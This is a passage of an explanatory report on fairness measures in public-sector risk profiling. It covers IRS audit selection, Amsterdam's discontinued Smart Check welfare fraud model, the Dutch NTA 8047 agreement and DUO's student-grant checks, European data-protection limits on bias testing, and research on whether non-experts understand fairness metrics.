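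The random forest that looked for any underreporting was right far more often than the linear model but brought in half as much revenue. It selected no taxpayers from the top fifth by income, probably because small errors on simpler returns are easier to predict with confidence.

The researchers then trained the model to equalise error rates across ten income groups. They had some reason to expect audit rates to rise with income, because equal recall produces more correct selections in groups with more underreporters. Audits shifted somewhat towards higher incomes, but the model still selected too few of the richest taxpayers, and revenue fell by more than three quarters.

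Part of the problem was that the training method equalised prediction errors across the whole population. The IRS can audit only the few people with the highest scores, and equality across the population does not guarantee equality within that small group. Even a version trained to give every income group the same audit rate failed to do so. A technique that balances recall on the audit list itself, as the Los Angeles method does, might have lost less revenue. But recall would still count a $300 error and a $300,000 error as one case each, so a list could have equal recall in every income group and still miss most of the unpaid tax among the highest earners.

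Requiring that audit rates never fall as income rises reduced revenue by only about $50 million, but the model barely met this rule, auditing the top seven income groups at the same rate. Predicting dollar amounts worked much better. Audit rates rose almost steadily with income, and revenue was more than three times as high. However, more people who had reported their taxes correctly were audited. On about 1.1 million audits, the no-change rate of 23.3% means about 260,000 audits that find nothing significant, compared with about 40,000 at a rate of 3.5%.

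The dollar model's audits would also cost four times the $125 million that the researchers estimate the IRS spent each year. When the researchers capped spending at $125 million and selected the largest predicted amounts first, audits chosen by the dollar model yielded only $2.2 billion, compared with $3.7 billion for the model designed to detect any underreporting. Ranking returns by predicted tax per dollar of audit cost raised the dollar model's total to $21.1 billion, but nearly all the audits then went to people with low incomes.

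For the invented returns, for example, checking the child costs $23 and yields an expected $196 per dollar spent, while checking the business costs $370 and yields only $32 per dollar. If the IRS instead subtracts the cost from the expected tax, the business return comes out ahead, $11,630 to $4,477. Elzayn and colleagues subtracted costs this way, and the racial pattern hardly changed.

Audits of low earners are cheap partly because IRS policy is to conduct most of them by mail and treat a failure to reply as an admission of error. Black and colleagues cite a study of EITC mail audits in which up to 75% ended in a finding against the taxpayer because the taxpayer didn't reply, the letter wasn't delivered or the answer was insufficient.

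### What the IRS changed from 2023

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's initial findings indicated it might be auditing Black taxpayers disproportionately. He ruled out using estimates of race to select individuals, but said the IRS was considering a broader objective than finding EITC overclaims. Changing what a model looks for is also legally safer than setting thresholds by race.

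In a second letter that September, the IRS (2023) announced that it would substantially reduce mail audits focused on refundable credits in the 2024 fiscal year. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. Its tests suggested that this change would reduce disparities and improve the return on audits. The agency was piloting two other ways of selecting EITC returns and promised to publish the results.

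Reducing the number of audits and changing the objective have different effects. If the IRS halved its EITC audits without changing how it selected them, the audit rate would fall from about 3% to 1.5% for Black claimants and from about 1% to 0.5% for other claimants. Black claimants would still be three times as likely to be audited. In April 2024, GAO concluded that the selection process for refundable credits could still better address equity.

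The agency has since lost much of the capacity it would need for more complex audits. Williamson and Chen (2026), in *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS*, report that it lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025, although its chief executive has insisted that staffing was adequate. Audits brought in $3.5 billion less that fiscal year, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. The loss of skilled auditors makes cheap mail audits more attractive. Federal policy has also turned against treating unequal effects as discrimination.

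Pressure to police the credits has probably also grown. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the improper share of refundable credit payments rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, or about $28.1 billion. It is unclear whether the 2023 selection changes are still in force. In September 2026, *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reported that audits still fell overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers, and that middle-income earners were the least likely to be audited.

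## Amsterdam: a fairness definition that failed in a live pilot

Amsterdam's welfare department went further than the US agencies described so far by choosing a single fairness measure, adjusting a model to meet it, and then checking whether the adjustment held when the model screened real applicants. The adjustment did not hold. The project, called Smart Check, began in 2019, and the city stopped it in November 2023 after a pilot of a few months.

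### What the city wanted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for social assistance, a caseworker reviews the application and can refer it to the investigations department if it looks suspicious. Investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit their home unannounced. The investigation may delay the applicant's payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on welfare policy, said this can mean the city has "wrongly harassed people".

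The city designed Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated, and treat groups more equally than caseworkers did. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

Officials had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after the authorities, partly using an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Amsterdam had once used a crude scorecard that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

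### The model and its training data

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a person's score. It had 15 inputs, including earlier benefit applications, assets, income and the number of addresses on file. The data team left out gender, nationality and age. They also left out postcode, which can stand in for ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

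The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, which obtained the code and worked on the story with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, found that more than half of these cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The model therefore learned to sort people whom somebody had already found suspicious. Its training data included almost none of the ordinary applications that make up most of the caseworkers' work.

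The label was also subjective. It recorded a judgement that an application deserved investigation, a much looser standard than proven fraud, and the city admitted that staff could interpret it differently. If staff had applied the label more readily to applicants from one group, the model would have learned to do the same.

### Why the city chose false positive share

The City of Amsterdam published its fairness handbook in May 2022, the same month its analysts first tested Smart Check. The handbook adapts the Fairness Tree from the Aequitas toolkit. For enforcement programmes such as fraud checks, the tree leaves a choice between the false positive share, the false discovery rate and the false positive rate.

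The welfare department chose to equalise the false positive share, so that the same proportion of each group would be wrongly investigated. Officials rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the efficiency of the predictions and not their overall effect on vulnerable groups. For example, suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 people in one group and 20 of 1,000 in another, and half of the flags in each group are wrong. The false discovery rates are equal, but 50 people in the first group face a needless investigation, compared with ten in the second.

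The false positive rate also has a practical drawback. To calculate it, the city would have to know how many of the people it did not flag had made no mistake, and it normally does not investigate them. According to the handbook, the false positive share avoids this problem because its denominator is everyone in the group.

The city should have hesitated at an earlier branch of the tree, where users decide whether they trust the labels before comparing errors. The handbook says trusting them is generally safe, but that was doubtful for Smart Check. When labels are untrustworthy, the tree recommends checking whether a decision would change if the person had belonged to another group. This requires a diagram of what causes what, and the handbook acknowledges that experts rarely agree on one. The handbook also advises discussing the definition of fairness with a representative sample of the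 people affected, but there is no sign that welfare recipients helped choose the measure for Smart Check.

### The first model's errors

The choice of measure decided which group appeared to be the victim. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first model.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | 1.53 |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | 1.29 |
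| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | 1.70 |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | 0.84 |

The model was harder on people without Dutch nationality by the first three measures, but harder on Dutch people by the last, because a larger share of the flags on Dutch people's applications were wrong. If the city had chosen to equalise the false discovery rate, the data team would have had to correct the model in the opposite direction, by flagging non-Dutch applicants on weaker grounds or Dutch applicants only on stronger ones.

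The base rates explain the reversal, and we can calculate them from the table. The false positive share and the false positive rate differ only in their denominators, so dividing the share by the rate gives the proportion of the group not worth investigating. For non-Dutch applicants this is 17.68/43.88, or 40.3%, so the base rate is 59.7%. For Dutch applicants it is 13.70/25.86, or 53.0%, so the base rate is 47.0%.

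| Out of 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Worth investigating but missed | 243 | 261 |
| Rightly left alone | 226 | 393 |

The model flagged many more non-Dutch applicants. The number of wrong flags rose, but the number of correct flags rose more, so a smaller share of the flags was wrong.

These figures also show a weakness in the city's measure. If the team had lowered the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to 13.70%, the same as for Dutch applicants, the model would have met the city's definition of fairness. But among people not worth investigating, 34.0% of the non-Dutch and 25.9% of the Dutch would still have been flagged, making a needless investigation about 1.3 times as likely for the non-Dutch. The choice between the two measures would matter much less for ordinary applications than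 it did for the test data, because few ordinary applicants in either group have made an error. With base rates of 4% and 3%, equal false positive shares would put the two false positive rates within about 1% of each other.

The base rates need not mean that non-Dutch people make more errors. Rates of around half are implausibly high for ordinary applicants, so they probably depend on whom staff chose to investigate. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 applicants in each group make an error, and that caseworkers find them all by investigating 64 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants and 50 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. The recorded base rates would be 47% and 60%, much like the real ones, only because caseworkers had investigated more Dutch applicants who had made no error.

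The city had some evidence of this pattern because it ran the same bias test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The first model was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men and about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch nationals. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports judged the model to be more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

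### Reweighting

The data team knew the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias. They decided to give some past cases more weight than others in training. The table shows the standard form of this method on 1,000 invented investigations. The weights make the label equally common in both groups.

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
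| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Western, worth investigating | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |

Before weighting, 60% of the non-Western cases and 40% of the Western ones were worth investigating. After weighting, the share was 50% in both groups. An input that had predicted the label only because it was more common among non-Western applicants no longer predicted it, so the model relied on it less.

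The team needed nationality only for training. The finished model scored everyone without it and applied the same threshold to all, so it did not sort individuals by group, which the Los Angeles method would have done.

The reweighted model had almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants and was equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny. But the team had corrected only for nationality, and the model was still more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

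The gap in the false discovery rate grew, as one would expect, because flags on non-Dutch applicants' applications had already been wrong less often, and these applicants now needed stronger grounds to reach the threshold.

Lighthouse Reports also found that the first model had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for people without children, and that reweighting widened the gap. Perhaps the model came to rely more on inputs that are common among parents. The city could not have noticed, because its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally on its algorithms, had warned officials about this kind of problem. He wrote that a model that was fair to migrants on average might still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in particular postcodes.

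### What happened in the pilot

Published accounts give different dates for the pilot. Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August 2023, while the Pulitzer Center says officials had set March as the starting date. Two city documents give April as the start but differ on the end. It ended in July according to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, and in August according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform.

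The accounts also disagree about what caseworkers did, which matters more. In the Pulitzer Center's account, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two. The Algorithm Register describes a process between these two. The model screened every application, and an enforcement employee checked each one it flagged before anyone opened a full investigation. Other staff processed the rest and could still refer an application they found suspicious.

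People therefore looked at the files, but the register mentions no independent screening by someone who had not seen the model's result. If there was none, the city could compare the model only with the caseworkers' earlier record, and it would have missed many false negatives because nobody systematically investigated the applications that the model had passed.

The model screened nearly 1,600 applications. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The bias by nationality reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. The number of investigations rose, although the main purpose had been to reduce it, and investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than before.

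The city's summary of its final evaluation, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. According to the summary, which gives no numbers, the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' findings are more credible because they rest on counts the city produced by running the journalists' tests on its records. However, the city could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model differ somewhat from those in its own bias report. These flaws in the counts mostly affect the results from before the pilot.

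### Why the correction did not hold

The threshold explains at least part of the rise in investigations. Lighthouse Reports suggests that 0.56 was too low because the model was trained on data in which errors were far more common than among ordinary applicants.

Suppose half of the training cases were worth investigating but only 5% of live applications are. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. If nothing else differs, the odds at every score are 19 times lower among live applicants. A live applicant at the 0.56 threshold has odds of 0.067, or a probability of about 6%. To flag only people with a true probability of at least 56%, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.96.

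A threshold of 56% suits an agency that considers a needless investigation slightly worse than a missed error. Investigating people with a 6% probability suits an agency that considers a missed error about 15 times worse than a needless investigation. Amsterdam had set out to protect people from needless investigations, so on these assumptions the threshold would have put the opposite priorities into practice.

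Raising the threshold would have been easy and would have reduced wrong flags in every group. It might not have removed the gaps between groups, because groups can differ in how many people score near one threshold even if they don't differ near another.

The change in population may also have made the reweighting overcorrect. The team had tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and the pilot began more than a year later. If the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants was smaller among the new applicants, the same correction would have been too large. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap between men and women also reversed, and the team had never corrected for gender.

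Some of the change may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a ratio of 1.22 would have a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 1.6, which includes 1, or no difference. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the interval would run from 1.01 to 1.47, and chance would be a less likely explanation. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. At the pilot's pace, this would have brought the total to three to five times as many applications, probably enough to tell a gap of this size from chance.

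The subjective label raises a further doubt, which more data would not have resolved. An applicant counted as wrongly flagged if staff decided that the application did not deserve investigation. Suppose the model flags 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applications that are equally suspicious, but staff are more lenient towards Dutch applicants. They might confirm 45 of the Dutch flags and 55 of the others. The figures would then show 55 wrong flags for Dutch applicants and 45 for the others, an apparent bias against the Dutch caused by leniency towards them. Nobody has shown that this happened in Amsterdam. But the pilot recorded more wrong flags for women and Dutch nationals, as the city had also found among its caseworkers, and the same doubt applies to both results.

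### The Participation Council's advice to stop

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, formally represented the people whom Smart Check would screen. City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021, explaining the data, the inputs and the bias analysis. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to end the experiment.

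The council gave several reasons. The model at that stage used applicants' year of birth, which the council considered discriminatory. It objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control over how the city used algorithms on residents' data. It also thought it disproportionate to process every applicant's personal data in this way when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

De Koning thought there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to accept the plan. But the argument about proportion was sound. The 3% roughly fits the city's own figures, since caseworkers flagged about 7% of people and more than half of the investigations found nothing. When errors are that rare, even a good model is usually wrong when it flags someone. Among 1,000 people, a model that found 60% of the errors and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else would flag 18 people correctly and 49 wrongly,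 so nearly three in four of its flags would be mistakes.

The data team removed age, reduced the number of inputs, and continued the project. The city's research platform describes the council's participation as meaningful and crucial to the project's development. The council did influence the inputs, but the city did not follow its main advice until the pilot had failed. By the time the analysts ran their first test in May 2022, the council had stopped taking part. One of its members, Anke van der Vliet, said that they had distrusted the plan from the start and that a discriminatory computer system was one of their fears.

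On 12 December 2023, within weeks of the decision to stop the pilot, the city's executive proposed abolishing the Participation Council, as recorded in the City of Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024). Nothing indicates that the two decisions were connected. Rules published by the City of Amsterdam (2025) provide for a new advisory council of benefit recipients and organisations that represent them.

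### Officials, experts and councillors

Other reviewers approved the project, including the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, but in early November 2023 De Zwart advised the city to give up Smart Check. He argued that it would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. He acknowledged that the city had followed every recommendation for responsible AI, but he thought the idea itself was bad. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) similarly argues that risk profiling in social security, law enforcement and migration has systematically led to human rights violations.

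De Zwart also asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to social assistance but had not applied for it. In such an assistive programme, someone selected by mistake would get a letter or a phone call instead of an investigation.

Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member of the city council, told the Pulitzer Center that councillors heard about the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start it. She felt that the city was informing them rather than asking for their approval. Councillors had already asked how the welfare department prevented bias in handling benefit applications, and the City of Amsterdam (2020) drafted a letter in response. Officials could have brought them the choice of fairness measure at any time in the following two years. IJmker thought that the project's many protocols had obscured political questions, such as what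 kind of profiling the city considers justified.

In a letter to the municipal audit office on 10 October 2023, the city's executive acknowledged the risk of bias in algorithms but rejected a ban (City of Amsterdam, 2023). About six weeks later, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm that showed such bias. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the end of the project in autumn 2024, but the other accounts agree on November 2023.) Councillors held a technical session on the evaluation in March 2024 and endorsed his decision on 17 April.

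Groot Wassink's formal reason was that the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. No pilot could have provided that certainty, because even a perfectly fair model will show some gap in a sample of 1,600 people. The handbook advises agreeing with stakeholders beforehand on how large a gap should count as bias. Setting that limit and using a sample large enough to test it would have made it easier to decide whether the model had failed or the city needed more data.

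The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte's work. IJmker and a colleague wondered whether the money would have been better spent on staff to contact residents in person.

### Back to the caseworkers

The city went back to having caseworkers screen applications, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a former city data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". He argued that many of de Zwart's objections also apply to caseworkers. Caseworkers may treat migrant women in one neighbourhood unfairly, and nobody would know without a test like the one the city ran on the model.

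Van der Vliet agreed that the existing process was discriminatory and said the Participation Council had always thought so. Her view and Berkers's are compatible, since stopping the model leaves the caseworkers' bias in place, but that bias does not justify a model that leads to more investigations without finding problems more reliably. Berkers's point would have been a stronger argument for Smart Check if the pilot had shown a smaller gap than the caseworkers' own, but the city had no good way to compare the two.

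Bodaar said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as assessing applications better than staff and treating groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. Amsterdam also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

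## The Dutch national agreement on testing profiling algorithms

Amsterdam had to find its own fairness measure and decide alone how large a gap between groups to accept. Since mid-2026, Dutch agencies have been able to use a national document, Dutch Technical Agreement (NTA) 8047, published by the Dutch standards institute NEN. It describes how to test a profiling algorithm, which uses data to pick out people for checks, further review or support, for possible discrimination.

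According to TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026), 35 organisations, including the tax agency, the interior ministry, universities and civil-society groups, worked on the agreement for more than a year. TNO, a research organisation, helped write the agreement and now offers to help agencies apply it.

The agreement is voluntary, and public bodies can use it free of charge. Digital Government's *Technical agreement on testing profiling algorithm now available* (2026) explains that it covers systems that do not count as AI under the EU's AI Act, such as fixed rules for selecting files. The interior ministry plans pilots to find out how the agreement works in practice and which government bodies need to start using it.

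### What an agency has to do

The 65-page agreement is broadly a checklist covering the algorithm's purpose and context, the data and assumptions behind it, testing and monitoring, and transparency and accountability. An agency defines what the algorithm is for, checks whether any variable is closely correlated with sex or background, and makes sure it has legal, ethical and technical expertise. It then tests for bias and decides whether the result is acceptable.

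One minimum requirement is demographic parity, which researchers in Allegheny County called statistical parity. It compares the share of each group that the algorithm selects. If the shares differ significantly, the agency must justify the difference or revise its approach.

The checks by DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, show what such a test involves. DUO pays more to students who live away from their parents. To find students who had not really moved out, it scored grant recipients by age, type of education and distance from their parents' address. Staff then chose whom to visit at home. The score did not use ethnic origin, but staff selected students with a non-European migration background for visits six times as often as students of Dutch or European origin, according to Weerts (2026) in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*. In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect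 discrimination and announced a €61 million compensation plan.

The invented figures below show a simplified version in which DUO visits every student the profile selects. The profile selects 30% of students who live near their parents and 5% of those who live further away, whatever their background.

| | Non-European migration background | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Students with the grant | 2,000 | 8,000 |
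| Living near their parents | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Selected, living near | 360 | 480 |
| Selected, living further away | 40 | 320 |
| Total selected | 400 (20%) | 800 (10%) |

The profile fails the parity test because it selects students with a migration background at twice the rate of other students. Students with a migration background make up 20% of grant holders but a third of those selected.

Demographic parity is practical for an agency like DUO because it requires no data on outcomes. Weerts points out that fraud labels usually exist only for people an agency has checked, the same problem that Amsterdam had with the false positive rate. But demographic parity does not measure whether the selections were correct, which Amsterdam's false positive share was meant to capture.

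### From a gap to a finding of discrimination

Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, wrote her report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens). She drew on the research literature and interviews with 14 data professionals in the public and semi-public sector. Her main point is that a fairness measure can reveal a difference between groups, but a lawyer has to establish several more things before calling that difference discrimination.

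The lawyer first identifies the disadvantage. According to Weerts, a targeted check is a disadvantage even if no penalty follows, because it makes a penalty more likely. The lawyer must also choose a comparison group of people in a similar situation, which for DUO means other students with the grant. If students with a migration background made up only 10% of all students, comparing them with all students would make them look over-represented by a factor of more than three, while the correct comparison gives a factor of 1.7.

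In the table, DUO selects the same share of both groups among students who live at similar distances from their parents, so the distance rule accounts for the whole gap. To justify the rule under European law, DUO would still have to show that it serves a legitimate aim and is suitable, necessary and proportionate.

Detecting misuse of grants is a legitimate aim, and few agencies will fail this step. To show that the profile is suitable, DUO could compare its precision with that of a random sample. Suppose 4% of all grant holders misuse the grant, compared with 6% of those the profile selects. DUO's 1,200 visits would then find 72 cases, while 1,200 random visits would find about 48. The lawyer and the data scientist need to define their terms, because some of Weerts's interviewees used "hit rate" for precision, while computer scientists normally use it for recall.

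The necessity test is whether a less harmful alternative exists. Suppose that without the distance rule, DUO's remaining criteria find 66 cases and select 13% of students with a migration background and just under 12% of the others. Weerts says an alternative can count as reasonable even if it costs marginally more or works slightly less well. DUO could therefore hardly argue that finding six more cases makes the distance rule necessary.

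If no such alternative existed, DUO would still have to weigh the profile's benefit against its harm. Under random selection, about 240 of the 1,200 home visits would be to students with a migration background, compared with 400 under the profile. DUO would have to justify 160 extra visits to this group by the 24 additional cases of misuse found overall. Whether it could do so depends on how intrusive a home visit is and how much the misuse costs, and no fairness measure includes either.

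Dutch law sets no numerical limit for an acceptable gap, and the American 80% rule does not apply. *Samenvatting Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen*, the research summary by the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, says agencies must judge each case separately. It advises them to leave the variable out when the statistics are uncertain. If an agency cannot fix an unjustified over-selection of a protected group, it may not use the algorithm.

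The working group behind NTA 8047 could not agree on whether a gap by ethnic origin can ever pass this test. *Principes voor profilering* (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, 2026) reports that the majority thought such a gap could be justified in theory. Amnesty International, Bits of Freedom and Controle Alt Delete replied that no justification exists in practice when governments profile people for risk, and that the agreement should not allow for one. If they are right, DUO would have to remove the gap no matter how many extra cases the distance rule found.

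### Why equalising a number may not help

Computer scientists have proposed hundreds of methods for making a model satisfy a fairness measure. Most of them maximize accuracy while keeping the gap between groups below a set limit. Weerts objects that such methods usually ignore the cause of the gap.

In the DUO example, the same gap could have several causes:

- **The rule may be a poor one.** Perhaps students with a migration background more often grew up in university cities and had no reason to move far. DUO should then drop the distance rule.
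- **The records may be biased.** If inspectors recorded misuse more readily in one group, DUO needs new data, preferably from random visits and with clearer instructions for inspectors.
- **One group may make more honest mistakes.** If some students misunderstand how to register their address, DUO could explain the rules to them before checking anyone.

An algorithm that only equalises selection rates would treat all three situations the same way. It could even close the gap by selecting 800 more students without a migration background for visits, which would raise their rate to 20% without sparing anyone in the other group a visit. Researchers call this "levelling down".

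Setting a separate threshold for each group would also raise a legal problem in the Netherlands, as it does in the United States. Dutch law generally forbids agencies from using a protected trait as a criterion. It allows some preferential treatment to reduce existing disadvantages, but Weerts considers this hard to distinguish from preventing discrimination.

None of the 14 people she interviewed used these correction methods, although Amsterdam had used them for Smart Check. Her objection is mainly conceptual and does not contradict the results from Los Angeles and Johnson County, where researchers equalised recall with little loss of precision. It is strongest when an agency distrusts its labels or cannot explain a gap, as in many fraud checks, and applies less when an agency offers help and trusts its label.

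### Who should do the analysis

The College voor de Rechten van de Mens advises agencies to have at least a legal expert, a subject expert and a data scientist do the analysis together. They should describe the disadvantage in plain language before choosing a measure. For DUO, the team might begin with "students get an inspector at the door because they live near their parents". The data scientist can calculate how often this happens in each group, but someone who knows student housing may be better able to explain why. The legal expert can then say whether that explanation would count as a justification.

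Users of the Fairness Tree usually work in the opposite order, answering a few questions to arrive at a measure. Some of the organisations in Weerts's study used the tree, but she urges caution because an agency must be able to explain why a measure suits its particular algorithm.

Several interviewees said developers should not decide what is proportionate, but that organisations sometimes leave too much of this decision to them. They wanted guidance on what information the decision requires and how to include everyone concerned. The institute's minimum team would help, but it includes no students. Civil-society groups helped write NTA 8047, which gave outsiders a say in the general method, but people affected by a particular algorithm may still have no say in how an agency uses it.

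### The case for not profiling at all

The state commission against discrimination and racism, which the government set up partly in response to the childcare benefits scandal, thinks testing is not enough. In May 2026 it called on the government to stop its current data-driven profiling and limit its further spread.

The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme argues that profiles built on past enforcement reproduce the bias of earlier checks. It also stresses that several agencies may single out the same people. A student whom DUO visits may belong to a family that the tax agency and the city also check more often. Each agency could judge its own gap in check rates to be small and justified, but testing one algorithm at a time cannot detect the combined effect on the family.

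Public oversight is also weak. People often do not know that an agency has profiled them, and registration in the government's Algorithm Register is voluntary. By March 2026, agencies had classified only 38 of the 1,392 registered algorithms as high-risk AI. Agencies also do not always act on warnings. The justice inspectorate found that the Dutch probation service used an algorithm about 44,000 times a year to predict reoffending, despite software errors, outdated data and variables that could stand in for migration background. The service had received warnings about possible discrimination in 2020 but took no concrete measures in the following years.

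The commission proposes random checks or checks on everyone instead. In the DUO example, 1,200 random visits would give both groups the same 12% chance of a visit but find 24 fewer cases. Checking everyone would find all 400 cases, but it would take more than eight times as many visits, and inspectors would visit 9,600 students without finding anything. Checking everyone makes more sense where an agency can check a claim from records with little effort.

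In 2024, Amnesty International asked the government to stop using risk-profiling algorithms to detect misuse of social benefits until it could guarantee that they did not discriminate. Van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*, reports that the organisation now wants a law banning governments from using such algorithms, and wants agencies to stop using them before the ban takes effect.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights does not consider risk profiling unlawful in every case, but it wants legislation and binding oversight. Cor Veenman, a senior scientist at TNO, told the organisation that an algorithm "with zero bias that delivers no results also fails its purpose".

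Some of Weerts's interviewees had practical objections to random checks. Inspectors may feel they are wasting their time on people who have almost certainly done nothing wrong, and when misuse is rare, an agency needs a very large sample to find any. These objections carry more weight if the profile works well. If 30% of the students selected by DUO's profile were misusing the grant, profiling would find 360 cases, compared with 48 from random visits. At 6%, the case for profiling is much weaker. The commission says that agencies often have no evidence that profiling works better than random checks, so they have not shown how much weight these objections deserve.

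An agency could find out by making some of its visits at random. This would also provide labels that do not depend on earlier suspicions. Weerts reports that Dutch organisations increasingly collect data this way. But random selection helps only if it determines who gets a visit. At DUO, staff chose from the students the profile had flagged, and they could have favoured one group just as easily when choosing from a random list.

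If the government keeps profiling people, the commission wants it to show beforehand that its systems do not discriminate and to monitor them continuously. Checking for discrimination by ethnic origin requires data that European law generally forbids agencies to use.

### Sensitive data and the AI Act

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing especially sensitive data, including ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Age and sex are not in this category, so agencies often test for discrimination on those grounds. An agency can ask people for explicit consent, but they must give it freely, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse. The GDPR also allows processing for a substantial public interest if national law provides for it. Weerts found no Dutch law that does so for discrimination tests in general.

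DUO's auditors got around this through Statistics Netherlands, which holds data on individuals' migration background and may allow research with them under strict conditions. Its data do not cover religion or sexual orientation. Some agencies have used postcodes as a rough substitute for migration background. Agencies can also use a tool from the government's economic research bureau that lets a third party run the test, so the agency never sees the sensitive data.

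Monterie (2026), in *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole*, reports that the Dutch data protection authority has recently allowed the tax agency to test its automated selection tools with sensitive data it already lawfully holds, where this is strictly necessary. The permission is temporary, and the agency must look for a lasting solution, possibly through experimental legislation. The agency may not correct a bias simply by adding the protected trait to the selection tool. The decision applies only to the tax agency, and similar permission would not help an agency that holds no data on ethnic origin.

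The AI Act contains its own exception, which allows the use of sensitive data to detect bias under strict conditions. Weerts writes that it covers only high-risk AI systems, and that courts have yet to settle which systems qualify and when the exception applies. Monterie (2026) reports in *AP waarschuwt* that from December 2027 certain organisations will also have to complete an assessment before using high-risk AI, and that the Dutch data protection authority has urged them to start preparing now.

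Fixed rules like DUO's fall outside the AI Act, so an agency that follows NTA 8047 cannot rely on this exception to test them for ethnic bias. If the agency replaced the rules with a machine-learning model that counted as high-risk, it might be legally allowed to run the test, even though the model would be harder to explain.

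## Whether non-specialists understand fairness measures: experiments and workshops

Under Dutch guidance, agencies should judge whether a gap between groups is acceptable, and Philadelphia's probation managers had to say how much worse one kind of error was than another. Few people who make such decisions have statistical training. Researchers have tested whether people without such training can understand fairness measures well enough to choose among them, but mostly with paid participants and hypothetical decisions about jobs and loans.

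### The hardest rule to understand

*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) reports two online surveys of adults recruited to resemble the US population. In the first, 147 people read about demographic parity, which in the hiring version meant that women should make up the same share of job offers as of applicants. Participants then answered nine questions, such as whether the rule always lets a manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. On average they got 6.2 right.

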